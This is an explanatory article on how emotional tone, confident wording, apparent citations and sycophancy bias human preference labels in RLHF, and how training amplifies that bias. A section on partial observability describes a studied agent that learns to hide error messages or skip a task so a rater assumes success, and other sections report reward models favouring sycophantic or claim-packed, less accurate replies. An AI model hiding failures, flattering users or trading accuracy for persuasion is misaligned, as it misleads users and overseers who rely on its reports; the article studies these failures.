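# How emotional and unverifiable text sways human preference labels in language model training

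## How human comparisons become a training signal

Companies train chatbots in stages. First, a language model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. This teaches it grammar and facts, along with many errors, but does not make it answer questions reliably. Later stages shape how it answers, and one of the most widely used is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers to the same question and choose the better one, and the company trains the model to produce more answers like the ones they chose.

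A rater is anyone who contributes a judgement to this process. Raters include paid crowdworkers, experts such as doctors or programmers, and ordinary users who click on one of two answers in a chat window. Each choice produces a preference label, a record of which of two answers to the same prompt the rater judged better.

Raters often cannot check whether an answer is true, so they may choose it because it sounds confident or warm, or appears to offer evidence. Training can then reward those qualities whether or not the answer is accurate.

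### From one choice to a trained model

In an invented case, a user writes that she has slept badly for months and asks whether a herbal supplement from the pharmacy would help. One answer is hedged. It says that the trials are small, that some people fall asleep a little sooner, and that the effect may not last, and it links to a named review for details. The other answer opens with the story of a widow who had not slept through a night since the funeral, took the capsules for a week and woke to birdsong. It ends by assuring the user that "studies prove" the supplement works. In this example, the hedged answer is the accurate one.

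A rater sees both responses and picks the one she thinks is better. Some interfaces also let her mark how much better, on a scale of five or eight points, but little of this detail is used in training. Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online book on RLHF, that teams have reduced even an eight-point scale to a binary signal before training on it. The label doesn't include her reasons. It also doesn't show that the preferred response was right, since both may have been wrong.

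The next step is a reward model, a second model that takes in a prompt and an answer and gives back a single number. Engineers fit it to the labels with the Bradley–Terry model, a rule that turns two scores into the chance that a rater prefers one answer to the other:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores. If the widow's story scores 1.4 and the hedged answer scores 0.4, the difference is 1. Since e^−1 is about 0.37, the chance that a rater chooses the story is 1/1.37, or about 73%. This chance depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both would not change it.

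Engineers train the reward model by working backward from the raters' choices, adjusting it until its scores make those choices as probable as possible. If 73 of 100 raters picked the widow's story, the best-fitting scores put it about one point ahead. The gap would be the same if those 73 had read the clinical trials before picking it, because the calculation uses only their choices.

In the last step, the language model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Engineers subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point, because the reward model is only accurate on text resembling what it was fitted to. A setting called β controls the strength of that penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, show that the exact solution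 to this trade-off multiplies the odds of producing one answer over another by e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their reward scores. With a gap of one point and β at 1, the factor is 2.7, the same as the odds among the raters. With β at 0.5, it is 7.4. Real training only approximates this solution, but a weak penalty can still lead the model to almost always produce the kind of answer that only a moderate majority of raters preferred.

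Direct preference optimisation uses the same labels and the same Bradley–Terry rule but needs no separate reward model, because it scores an answer by how much more probable it has become than under the starting model. Training directly raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and makes the largest adjustments when the model scores the rejected answer higher.

OpenAI used the whole process to build InstructGPT from its earlier model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers for the model to imitate and then ranked between four and nine of its answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside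 a model) to those of a GPT-3 with 175 billion.

Those contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and reward models in a side experiment predicted the choices of the raters they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy. That leaves many close calls, where even a slight effect of tone could decide the label. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a paper on safety testing in mental health, cites a review of major RLHF papers in which most methods sections gave no agreement statistics.

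### What a rater can and cannot check

A claim is unverifiable if the rater cannot check it with the time, sources and knowledge available in the labelling task, so the same sentence can be verifiable in one task but not in another. It helps to sort claims by how hard they are to check.

A rater can check some things about an answer on the spot, such as whether it addresses the question, keeps to a word limit, gets a sum right or agrees with a document on her screen.

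Other claims need a search or an expert to verify. A rater can find out in a minute whether the review cited in the hedged answer exists, if the task lets her open the link. Checking whether it supports the sentence that cites it might take an hour and some training in statistics. Whether raters can do this depends heavily on the labelling protocol, which sets who rates, what they are asked, how long they have, and what sources or help they get. A rater who is paid per comparison and has no browser has to take such claims on trust.

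Some claims are impossible to check, even for an expert with more time. The answer doesn't name the widow, and a language model may well have made her up. "Studies prove" refers to no particular study, so an expert could show that the supplement does not work, and hence that the sentence misleads, but she could not examine the studies themselves. A rater's only defence against such claims is to count the missing source against the answer.

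A diligent rater will therefore mark down the hedged answer about the supplement if its link is dead or its figure is misquoted. The answer with the widow's story avoids that risk because the rater has no way to check it.

Research easily drifts towards what people can check, as Ouyang and colleagues' measurements of truthfulness illustrate. They counted invented facts only on closed-domain tasks, such as summarising a given text, where the rater can compare the answer with the source. InstructGPT invented facts on these tasks about half as often as GPT-3, 21% against 41%. But summarisation, extraction and closed question answering made up under 9% of the prompts behind the reward model's data, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Ouyang and colleagues also found gains on TruthfulQA, a public test with no source text, so the improvement was not confined to tasks where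 raters could check a source. They acknowledged that the two measures capture only a small part of what truthfulness means.

A persuasive feature is a property of an answer that can win a choice without making the answer more accurate. Research on preference labels has concentrated on a handful:

- Emotional tone: warmth, sympathy, a moving story.
- Assertiveness, or how confidently an answer states its claims, whether or not they are true. Experiments have found that confident answers seem more accurate to raters.
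- A show of evidence, which runs from real citations through unexplained statistics to the bare phrase "studies prove".
- Agreement with the user and flattery. The usual word is sycophancy, when they come at the expense of accuracy or sound advice.
- Length and formatting. Lambert considers these easier to detect and correct in training than sycophancy, which he traces to habits in people that labelling criteria often miss.

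None of these is a fault in itself. A true answer may be warm, confident and well sourced, and its confidence may be deserved.

### When a liking for warmth is a bias

Whether a rater who prefers the warmer answer has made a mistake depends on what the label is meant to measure. Suppose a researcher rewrites the hedged answer about the supplement in a kinder voice but keeps every claim, every hedge and the link. The two versions are a matched pair, meaning that they differ only in the feature under test. If the researcher asked raters to choose the more accurate answer, a consistent preference for the kinder version is a bias, because both versions are equally accurate. The same preference is what the researcher wanted to record if raters were asked which answer a tired and worried person would rather read.

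Most labelling tasks ask for something vaguer, such as the better or more helpful answer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), drawing on sixty years of survey research in *Position*, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Their labels then differ because they answered different questions, not because they disagree about quality. The paper gives three conditions under which a label is a reasonable measurement: raters share an understanding of what they are judging, they hold stable views about it, and the task captures those views without systematic distortion. A reward model should not learn from changes in choice caused by surface wording or the order of presentation.

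One way to test raters is to check whether they are consistent. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from two public datasets of human ratings, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, so the inconsistency had not simply averaged out. The remaining labels were not necessarily truer, and judgements of harm differ from judgements of fact. The test also misses consistent errors, as the paper acknowledges. A rater who always reads "helpful" as "comforting" will pick the widow's story every time, and only checking how she understood the question would reveal the problem.

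Even under a broad instruction, not every preference for the story is equally legitimate. A rater may like it because it is kind, or because she now believes that the supplement works. In the second case she wanted a true answer and did not get one, and she would presumably change her vote if she learned the facts. A preference that survives correction is a better candidate for a real preference than one that rests on a false belief. This is a problem for training because both preferences produce the same label.

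Instructions to labellers can also change which qualities the labels favour. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when they labelled training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, "since this is what we really care about". The training and evaluation labels therefore measured somewhat different things. An earlier paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), warns more generally that when the same raters supply the training labels and the final grades, a good result shows only that the model has fitted those raters, which it may have done by exploiting quirks of the labelling process.

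### Human labels in 2026

Human comparison is no longer the only source of reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the method from a statistical perspective, describes two substitutes. In AI feedback, another model makes the comparisons at a fraction of the cost. With verifiable rewards, a program checks the answer, as it can for a mathematics problem with a known result. Neither solves the problem of scoring answers to the sleep question. No program can mark an answer about a supplement right or wrong, and an AI judge substitutes for human choice with its own biases and overconfidence. According to the review, many systems therefore keep some human supervision.

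Anthropic and Google both report using human preference data in training. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says that the company engages workers through data platforms for tasks including "preference selection". The card's passage on these workers gives neither the number of labels nor the instructions. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning, and states that Anthropic may train on chats when users send feedback with the thumbs buttons or otherwise allow it. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) and *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* both name human-preference data as part of the later training of the Gemini 3 Pro family. Google's summary does not say how much there was or who supplied it.

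The European Union's AI Act requires the two summaries, with enforcement since August 2026. *GPAI Training Transparency*, an assessment of 80 such summaries by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, found vague and incomplete information. Google's voluntary disclosures are also incomplete. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, from a university centre that grades AI developers on openness, marks the company's methods of acquiring data, including human annotation, as "Not disclosed". Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model has been released with its full human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it.

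Outsiders have a narrower range of data to study. Nvidia has released the HelpSteer datasets, which Lambert calls the largest recent releases of human preferences for models. Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers and vote, has also released some of its votes. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) trains reward models on 155,577 of them, plus 10,000 examples that Arena had flagged as the work of bots or hostile users. Evidence about what sways raters therefore comes mostly from open votes like these and from people whom researchers recruit. Unlike crowdworkers, visitors to a voting site have no rulebook, and neither group necessarily behaves like the raters inside a large developer.

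## What theory predicts when raters cannot check a claim

The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a single score, whatever the raters' reasons for choosing it. To see what happens when raters cannot check a claim, it helps to split the difference between two scores into a part for accuracy and a part for persuasive features:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × accuracy difference + c × persuasion difference))

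Both differences are A's value minus B's. The weight a measures how strongly a real difference in accuracy affects the rater's choice, and c measures the same effect for emotional tone, assertiveness or a show of evidence.

In the sleep example, suppose the hedged answer (A) is one unit more accurate and the widow's story (B) is one unit more moving. If a is 0.4 and c is 0.7, the two parts add up to 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3, and a rater picks B with probability 1/(1 + e^−0.3), or about 57%. These numbers are illustrative, but a rater is more likely to pick B than A whenever c is larger than a.

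### What happens to the two weights

Suppose the widow's story would read the same whether or not the supplement worked, and the rater can't look anything up. Then the rater's choice cannot depend on whether the supplement works, so a is zero. But c need not fall, because the story is still as moving as before.

It may even rise. A rater who cares about accuracy but cannot check it will look for other signs of it, and tone is one of them. Let k be the weight she puts on her own checking, from 0 (she can check nothing) to 1 (she can check everything). The remaining weight, 1 − k, goes on what the tone leads her to expect. If w is how much she values accuracy, m is how much extra accuracy she expects from a moving or confident answer, and t is how much she simply likes such answers, then:

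a = w × k

c = t + w × m × (1 − k)

With w at 2, m at 0.25 and t at 0.3, the weights in the sleep example correspond to a k of 0.2.

| Weight on her own checking (k) | a | c | Chance that she picks B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 15% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 57% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 69% |

The rater's tastes stay the same, but she goes from mostly choosing the accurate answer to mostly choosing the moving one when she can no longer check the claim. The figures leave out luck in individual checks, which would pull them all a little towards 50%. A rater who suspects every touching story of being a sales pitch would have a negative m, and losing the ability to check would make her warier of B.

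A rater can reasonably use tone to judge accuracy if confident or vivid answers have usually been right in her experience. This becomes unreliable when training teaches a model to sound confident or vivid without being accurate. OpenAI may have seen a mild version of this problem in 2019, when models it trained to summarise articles mostly copied whole sentences. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* offers one explanation, which is that some raters looked for copied text as a quick test of accuracy. The test was sound because copying is an easy way to avoid errors, but it taught the models to copy when the researchers wanted summaries.

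### Why more raters do not help

Some raters misread an answer or click the wrong button. These errors average out over many labels if they go both ways equally often, but a shared preference for emotionally moving answers does not average out.

If three independent raters each have a 57% chance of picking B, their majority picks it 61% of the time. For eleven raters the figure is 69%, and for 101 it is about 93%. By Condorcet's jury theorem, the majority of a large group of independent voters is almost always right if each voter is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, and almost always wrong if the reverse holds. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, point out that majority votes can turn weakly bad judgements into worse ones.

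How much harm this does depends on how the developer stores the votes. If every vote goes into the training data separately, extra raters only make the estimate of 57% more precise, and the reward model learns a gap of 0.3 in B's favour. If the developer instead reduces the votes on each comparison to one majority label, the gap grows to 0.45 with three votes and to about 2.6 with 101, where B wins 93% of such comparisons. The bias remains either way, and a method that gives less weight to raters who disagree with the majority would give less weight to those who chose the accurate answer.

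Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, similarly suggest that raters under sustained strain may come to favour answers that offer immediate comfort. If 20% of labels come from strained raters, and strain makes those raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, overall preference for that answer rises by three points, from 50% to 53% for an evenly matched pair. Collecting more labels under the same conditions will not remove this shift.

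They distinguish this from correlation between raters. Raters who work for the same vendor on the same schedule may err together, so each adds less new information. In their example, 1,000 raters in teams of 200, with a within-team correlation of 0.1, provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. Correlation doesn't change the average preference, but it makes that average harder to measure. It would also make the majority in the sleep example less predictable. With the same correlation, the majority of 101 raters from one team would pick B about two-thirds of the time, instead of 93% of the time.

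The paper presents a hypothesis without rater data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF raters, and most of the public evidence on strain comes from content moderation. Their warning about quality control doesn't depend on stress, though. Developers often check labels by seeing whether raters agree, and raters who share a bias will pass that check.

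### How training enlarges a small gap

The reward model now scores B 0.3 points above A. How far this changes the language model's answers depends on β, the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Engineers usually call this a KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For each answer, the training program works out

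penalised reward = reward − β × log(probability now / probability at the start)

An answer that is now ten times as probable as at the start has a log ratio of 2.3, so it loses 0.23 points when β is 0.1. The KL divergence is the average log ratio over the answers the model now writes.

Training reaches its optimum when every answer has the same penalised reward, so a reward gap multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer by e^(gap/β). With a gap of 0.3 and β at 0.1, the odds of B over A grow by a factor of e^3, or about 20. A model that was equally likely to write either answer before training would then write B about 95% of the time, although only 57% of raters preferred it. A model that initially wrote B 10% of the time would end at 69%. Even the three-point shift in the stress example, worth 0.12 points of reward, would multiply the odds by 3.3.

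These figures apply only if the reward is still on the scale of the Bradley–Terry model, and developers often rescale it. OpenAI's 2019 team, for example, adjusted rewards to have a variance of 1 on the starting model's answers. An outsider can therefore learn little from a penalty weight of 0.1 unless she also knows the scale of the reward.

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show that standard RLHF can distort preferences even when the reward model represents them perfectly. With no KL penalty, if 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% the other, the model that earns the most reward always gives the first answer. They call the near-total loss of minority preferences "preference collapse". To treat minority tastes fairly, they replace the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that the model gives answers in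 the same proportions as raters prefer them. On the sleep question, this would lower B's share from 95% to 57%, which removes the amplification but keeps the raters' bias.

The raters' average preference must also favour the wrong answer. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse cases where a user states a false belief and the model can agree or correct it. For pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer, they average the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing one. (In the sleep example, the equivalent number is c − a, or 0.3.) Assuming unlimited data and a reward model that can fit the raters' choices exactly, they prove that light training makes the model more sycophantic if this average is positive.

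The effect of light training depends on the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, more than on how many comparisons that answer wins. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, but in the tenth the error is so blatant that 99% choose the correction. The average log-odds are about −0.28, so light training would reduce sycophancy. A few errors that everyone can see may therefore offset many small preferences for agreement. This can fail under heavier training, because a handful of agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can dominate the result. A model that almost never agrees with the false belief before training will change very little.

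Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction on factual questions with a user's mistaken belief added. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement scored higher and fell on the others. This supports the link between reward and behaviour, but it doesn't show that raters' bias produced the faulty rewards, because the researchers did not trace the scores back to the raters.

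They also conjecture that the problem is worse when people label answers to their own prompts, because such raters are more likely to share the mistaken belief. If so, training on users' thumbs-up clicks would produce more sycophancy than training on independent raters' labels.

### When raters see only part of what happened

The raters described so far see the whole answer and lack only the facts behind it. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study a rater who also sees only part of what the AI system did. For example, she might see a log of a software installation but not the installation itself. She forms a belief about what happened and compares logs by how good she expects the outcomes to be, following the same logistic rule. Ordinary RLHF treats her choices as if she had seen everything. With unlimited comparisons, it selects the behaviour that looks best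 to her, which may not be the one that works best.

They define two ways this can go wrong, both relative to the best behaviour. In deceptive inflation, the rater overestimates the system by more than she would have overestimated the best behaviour, and the system looks better to her as a result. In overjustification, she underestimates the system by less than she would have underestimated the best behaviour, but the actual results are worse because the system has sacrificed too much to make its good work visible. They prove that when the behaviour that looks best to the rater is not the best, it must show at least one of these failures. "Deceptive" here means that the system systematically causes false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, whether or not it intends to.

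In their example of deceptive inflation, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on its chips. Success earns 10 points and failure loses 5. The agent can also discard error messages, but hiding a failure this way loses a further r points because the user objects to it. If CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the rater cannot tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried, which would have lost no points.

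Suppose r is 5 and the rater thinks there is a 40% chance that a silent log conceals a failure. She then values silence at 0.4 × −10 = −4 points, so she prefers it to an honestly reported failure, which scores −5. Training on her choices teaches the agent to hide its errors, even though each hidden failure actually scores −10. The agent stops hiding them only if she puts the chance of a hidden failure above 5/(5 + r), which is 50% here.

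In the example of overjustification, the agent has installed Python and must add the numerical library NumPy. Success earns 5 points and failure loses 1. The default log records only errors, so a successful installation looks the same as one the agent skipped. The agent can prove its success with a long, detailed log, but the rater dislikes the clutter. Suppose the installation works 90% of the time and the clutter takes away 1 point. If the rater thinks it less than 70% likely that silence means success, the agent learns to produce the long log. If she trusts silence more than that, the agent learns to skip NumPy and let her assume it is installed, which is deceptive inflation again. The agent doesn't learn the best behaviour, which is to install NumPy quietly, at any level of trust.

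The widow's story is like the hidden error because it looks better than it is. An answer written for a suspicious rater might instead be like the long log, with citations and explanations that the reader doesn't need.

The proof rests on strong assumptions. It assumes that a single rater with fixed goals calculates expected outcomes, that what she sees follows predictably from what happened, and that training finds the behaviour that looks best to her. Lang and colleagues admit that real people do not reason this way, but expect real problems to be at least as bad. They also assume that the rater doesn't know how the agent generally behaves. A perfect reasoner who did know would judge it correctly on average, even without seeing the work. Experienced raters might therefore learn some scepticism that protects them, but they would have to relearn it whenever training changed the model.

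Lang and colleagues tested the two examples with a simulated rater, and the agent's behaviour changed almost exactly where the theory predicted. They also tried a training method that accounted for the rater's limited view. In three of four test settings, it found the best behaviour where ordinary RLHF had failed, though they attributed one of these successes to luck. The method requires knowing what the rater believes when she sees each log, and no developer knows this about real people. The simulations also don't show how language models trained on real raters behave. The paper cites an experiment by Wen and colleagues as evidence, but researchers dispute that experiment.

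### What only experiments can settle

The mathematics shows what follows from given values of a and c, but not how large they are in real raters. Irving and Askell argue more generally that whether people judge well enough to train AI systems is an empirical question, and that the field needs social scientists to answer it. Their main example is debate, a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. They expect debate to amplify the judge's strengths and weaknesses. A judge who changes her mind when someone exposes her bias could reach better answers than she would alone, while a judge who welcomes arguments that flatter her bias would train the debaters to supply them. They suggest, as an intuition, that a threshold of ability may separate the two outcomes, and they do not claim to know which side most people are on.

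Irving and Askell are just as uncertain about emotion. They suggest that people may be better at judging calm, factual arguments than ones designed to stir strong feelings, but allow that the opposite could be true. In the two-term model, this means even the sign of c is uncertain.

The model is also only an approximation. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) shows this for raters who choose among more than two answers. The logistic rule assumes that adding a third answer does not change the relative odds of the first two. This assumption fails when some answers are nearly identical. If raters see the hedged answer next to three versions of the widow's story, the 57% who prefer the story split evenly among the versions, so each version gets 19% of the choices and the hedged answer gets 43%. A reward model fitted to these choices would rank the hedged answer first, even though most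 raters preferred the story.

Xu and colleagues produced the same kind of reversal by offering one answer from GPT-3.5 alongside three from GPT-4. They consider the flaw minor in ordinary training on pairs of answers. But not all preference data comes in pairs. In 2019, OpenAI's raters chose among four options.

Pairs also make it easier to measure the weights. A researcher can estimate c by showing raters matched pairs that differ in tone. Estimating a requires answers of known accuracy that the raters cannot easily tell apart. Irving and Askell recommend questions that the experimenter can answer and the judge cannot, and that have a plausible false answer. In one of their informal trials, two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science, and a layperson sided with the one who was lying. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert never realised it.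 A low a can therefore come from confusion alone, without any emotional appeal.

Experiments of this kind need a known answer to score the raters against, so they cannot use claims that nobody can check, such as the widow's account of her week on the capsules. Researchers have to use claims that an expert can verify and the rater cannot. The results apply to claims like the widow's only if raters treat both kinds of claim alike.

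## Experiments on confident wording and apparent evidence

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether a confident tone sways paid crowdworkers, using answers the researchers could check themselves.

In their first experiment, which did not vary tone, crowdworkers judged 900 texts that summarised news articles, described products or gave instructions for everyday tasks. Four language models had written most of them, and the rest were reference texts from the source datasets. One group scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever standard seemed important to them. Another group marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error.

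When the researchers fitted the scores to the error marks, refusing a reasonable request lowered a text's score the most. Factual errors and inconsistencies, where a text misstated something in the prompt, lowered it much less. The people who gave the scores may have cared little about these errors or may not have noticed them, and the regression doesn't show which.

Hosking and colleagues also planted some texts that answered a different prompt. Crowdworkers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors in them, although their instructions were to judge the facts regardless of the prompt. A bad first impression apparently influenced their judgment of the facts.

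### Confident wording and missed errors

In the second experiment, the researchers varied the tone of answers by giving five models one of four hidden instructions or none. The models wrote 1,500 answers. The cautious instruction was to answer defensively and uncertainly, as if the model did not know the topic. The assertive one was to answer with authority, as if the model knew the topic well. The other two were to use simple words, as if for a child, or to use long words and technical terms. Separate groups of crowdworkers scored the quality of each answer, marked its errors, and rated how assertive and complex it was.

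An instruction like this can change how many errors an answer actually contains, so the three authors checked 300 answers for each kind of error and used their own verdicts as the expert standard. The table gives the share of answers in which each group found an error, excluding refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Factual errors: crowdworkers | Factual errors: authors | Inconsistencies: crowdworkers | Inconsistencies: authors |
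|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex words | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

Crowdworkers marked a factual error in 7.1% of cautious answers but in only 2.2% of assertive ones. When the authors checked the answers themselves, they found more errors in the assertive ones. Crowdworkers marked errors more than half as often as the authors did in cautious answers, but less than a tenth as often in assertive answers. Difficult vocabulary had no comparable effect. Crowdworkers found about as many factual errors in complex answers as in simple ones, while the authors found somewhat fewer in the complex answers.

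Crowdworkers also missed more inconsistencies when the answer was assertive, which is more surprising because a rater needs only the prompt on her screen to catch one. They could in principle check facts too, since the instructions asked them to use Wikipedia or Google. But they earned 60 pence per pair of answers, and median pay came to more than £13 an hour, so a typical rater spent less than three minutes looking for seven kinds of error in two answers. Many claims that she could have checked with more time were therefore unverifiable in practice.

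In the two-weight model, these results concern treating confidence as a sign of accuracy, not simply liking it. The crowdworkers were asked to find errors, and tone changed how many they found.

The expert standard is the weakest part of the experiment. Hosking and colleagues knew what they expected to find, and an answer's tone could reveal which instruction had produced it. They acknowledge that their verdicts were not strictly unbiased. The samples were also small. Their percentages match counts of 6 faulty answers out of 48 for the cautious instruction and 14 out of 57 for the assertive one, a difference that chance could produce. But crowdworkers marked factual errors three times as often in the cautious answers, which would suggest a bias even if both sets were equally accurate.

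### Why the correlation with quality is not causal

Ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.53 for complexity and quality. The 0.68 may not show how strongly raters prefer confidence, because good answers may strike people as more assertive, as Hosking and colleagues point out. The wording of the question makes this more likely, since it appeared under the heading "Persuasiveness" and asked how "assertive and persuasive" the answer was, and an answer can be persuasive because it is good.

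The hidden instructions are better evidence about cause, because the researchers chose them before anyone rated the answers. The assertive instruction led to slightly higher quality scores, and the cautious one led to the lowest. However, the instructions changed more than the wording. Under the cautious instruction, refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%, and the remaining answers tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims. When asked how to make sloe gin, one cautious model said it did not know much about sloe gin and described how to make ordinary gin instead. A rater might give this answer a low score because the recipe is missing, regardless of the tone. In a matched pair, both answers would give the same recipe and differ only in how confidently the model presented it.

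Hosking and colleagues also found that, at the same quality score, answers from Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, seemed more assertive than answers from Command, which Cohere had fine-tuned on preference scores. They suggest that RLHF may raise assertiveness more than quality, but they call this evidence preliminary because the two models differed in other ways too. Two of the three authors worked at Cohere.

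These models all date from 2023, and current ones make fewer obvious mistakes. More recently, *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) studied reliance, meaning whether people act on an answer, rather than how they grade its quality.

### Citations that people rarely check

Even an unopened link suggests that a claim has a source. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested whether that suggestion is enough to raise people's trust in an answer. In March 2024, they had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, and the researchers cut each one to three sentences.

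Each participant saw no citations, one citation or five. The citations were small numbers that revealed a web address when the mouse hovered over them. Some participants got links from a Google search on the answer, while others got random links from searches on other people's questions. The program looked up even the relevant links after GPT-4 had written the answer, so they were not the chatbot's sources.

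Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The first citation accounted for most of the increase, and the difference between one and five was not statistically significant.

The evidence that irrelevant links raised trust is less clear than the paper's abstract suggests. After adjustment for participants' backgrounds, relevant links raised trust by 0.39 points, and random links raised it by 0.27 points less. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increase trust, but the remaining gain of 0.13 points is hard to distinguish from zero when each estimate has a standard error of about 0.09. They also analysed some 3,040 ratings as if they were independent, although each participant gave about ten, which makes the estimates look more precise than they are.

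Participants rarely checked the links. Of the 197 people who saw links, 83 hovered over at least one, but they did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with links, about 10%. Hovering showed them only the address. They trusted the answers they checked less than the others. Checking may not have caused this, because participants chose when to check, and a person who already doubts an answer is more likely to look. Answers with random links that participants had checked received an average trust rating of 7.55, no better than answers without links. Finding random links didn't seem to hurt the chatbot's reputation, since trust in its later answers did not fall.

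Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger test with 4,927 people, a sample representative of US adults. They used text from Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries Google shows for some searches, on nine topics such as gun control and adult vaccines. They randomly assigned participants to see the text with or without reference links. For those who saw links, they also randomised whether the links were valid or were broken, invalid or made up.

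Links raised trust whether or not they were valid, which is stronger evidence than Ding and colleagues had that people respond to the mere look of a citation. The effect was larger among people with less education. In the sleep example, the link to a real review would increase trust in the hedged answer, but a link that leads nowhere might do as much for the widow's story.

Li and Aral also tested coloured highlighting that marked the passages the AI was sure or unsure about. Some participants saw only low-confidence highlighting, and others saw both high- and low-confidence highlighting in the same answer. Both versions lowered trust. No participant saw high-confidence highlighting alone, so every highlighted answer expressed some doubt. The assertive answers in Hosking and colleagues' earlier experiment were written under instructions to express none. Both findings fit the explanation that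 people mark down any sign of doubt, even though they seem opposed. If so, people would also mark down an accurate answer about a supplement with weak evidence, because it has to express some doubt.

The people in these two experiments judged how much they trusted an answer. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes a task closer to labelling, in which people evaluated answers from several language models over three rounds. They too relied heavily on surface cues, including length, formality and the number of citations.

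### Answers packed with claims

An answer can also seem well supported because it contains many facts, with or without links. The largest experiments on this come from research on political persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement on a percentage scale before and after the conversation. The researchers compared the change with that of a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

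In each conversation, the model received one of eight randomly assigned instructions. The most effective was to supply facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques from political campaigning, moral reframing (fitting an argument to the listener's values) and deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's own experience), did worse than the simple instruction.

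The researchers then used GPT-4o, which professional fact-checkers validated, to count the checkable claims in about 91,000 conversations. Each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. This is a correlation across the eight instructions, which changed more than the number of claims, so it doesn't show the effect of adding one claim alone.

Accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. Overall, 81% of claims were accurate. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to supply facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy also dropped, from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another.

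The evidence leans towards false claims being a by-product of making so many claims, rather than being more persuasive in themselves. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it persuaded people no better than it did under the usual instruction to supply facts. This was a weak test, because the instruction to invent raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all conditions, though, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

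One part of the study resembles RLHF. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the participant's opinion, rather than which reply a rater would choose. At each turn, the language model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the program sent the one with the highest score. For two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and added about one claim per conversation. It also lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, although nobody had asked for false claims. This drop was small, but it came from choosing among a dozen or so replies, which is much milder selection than full training.

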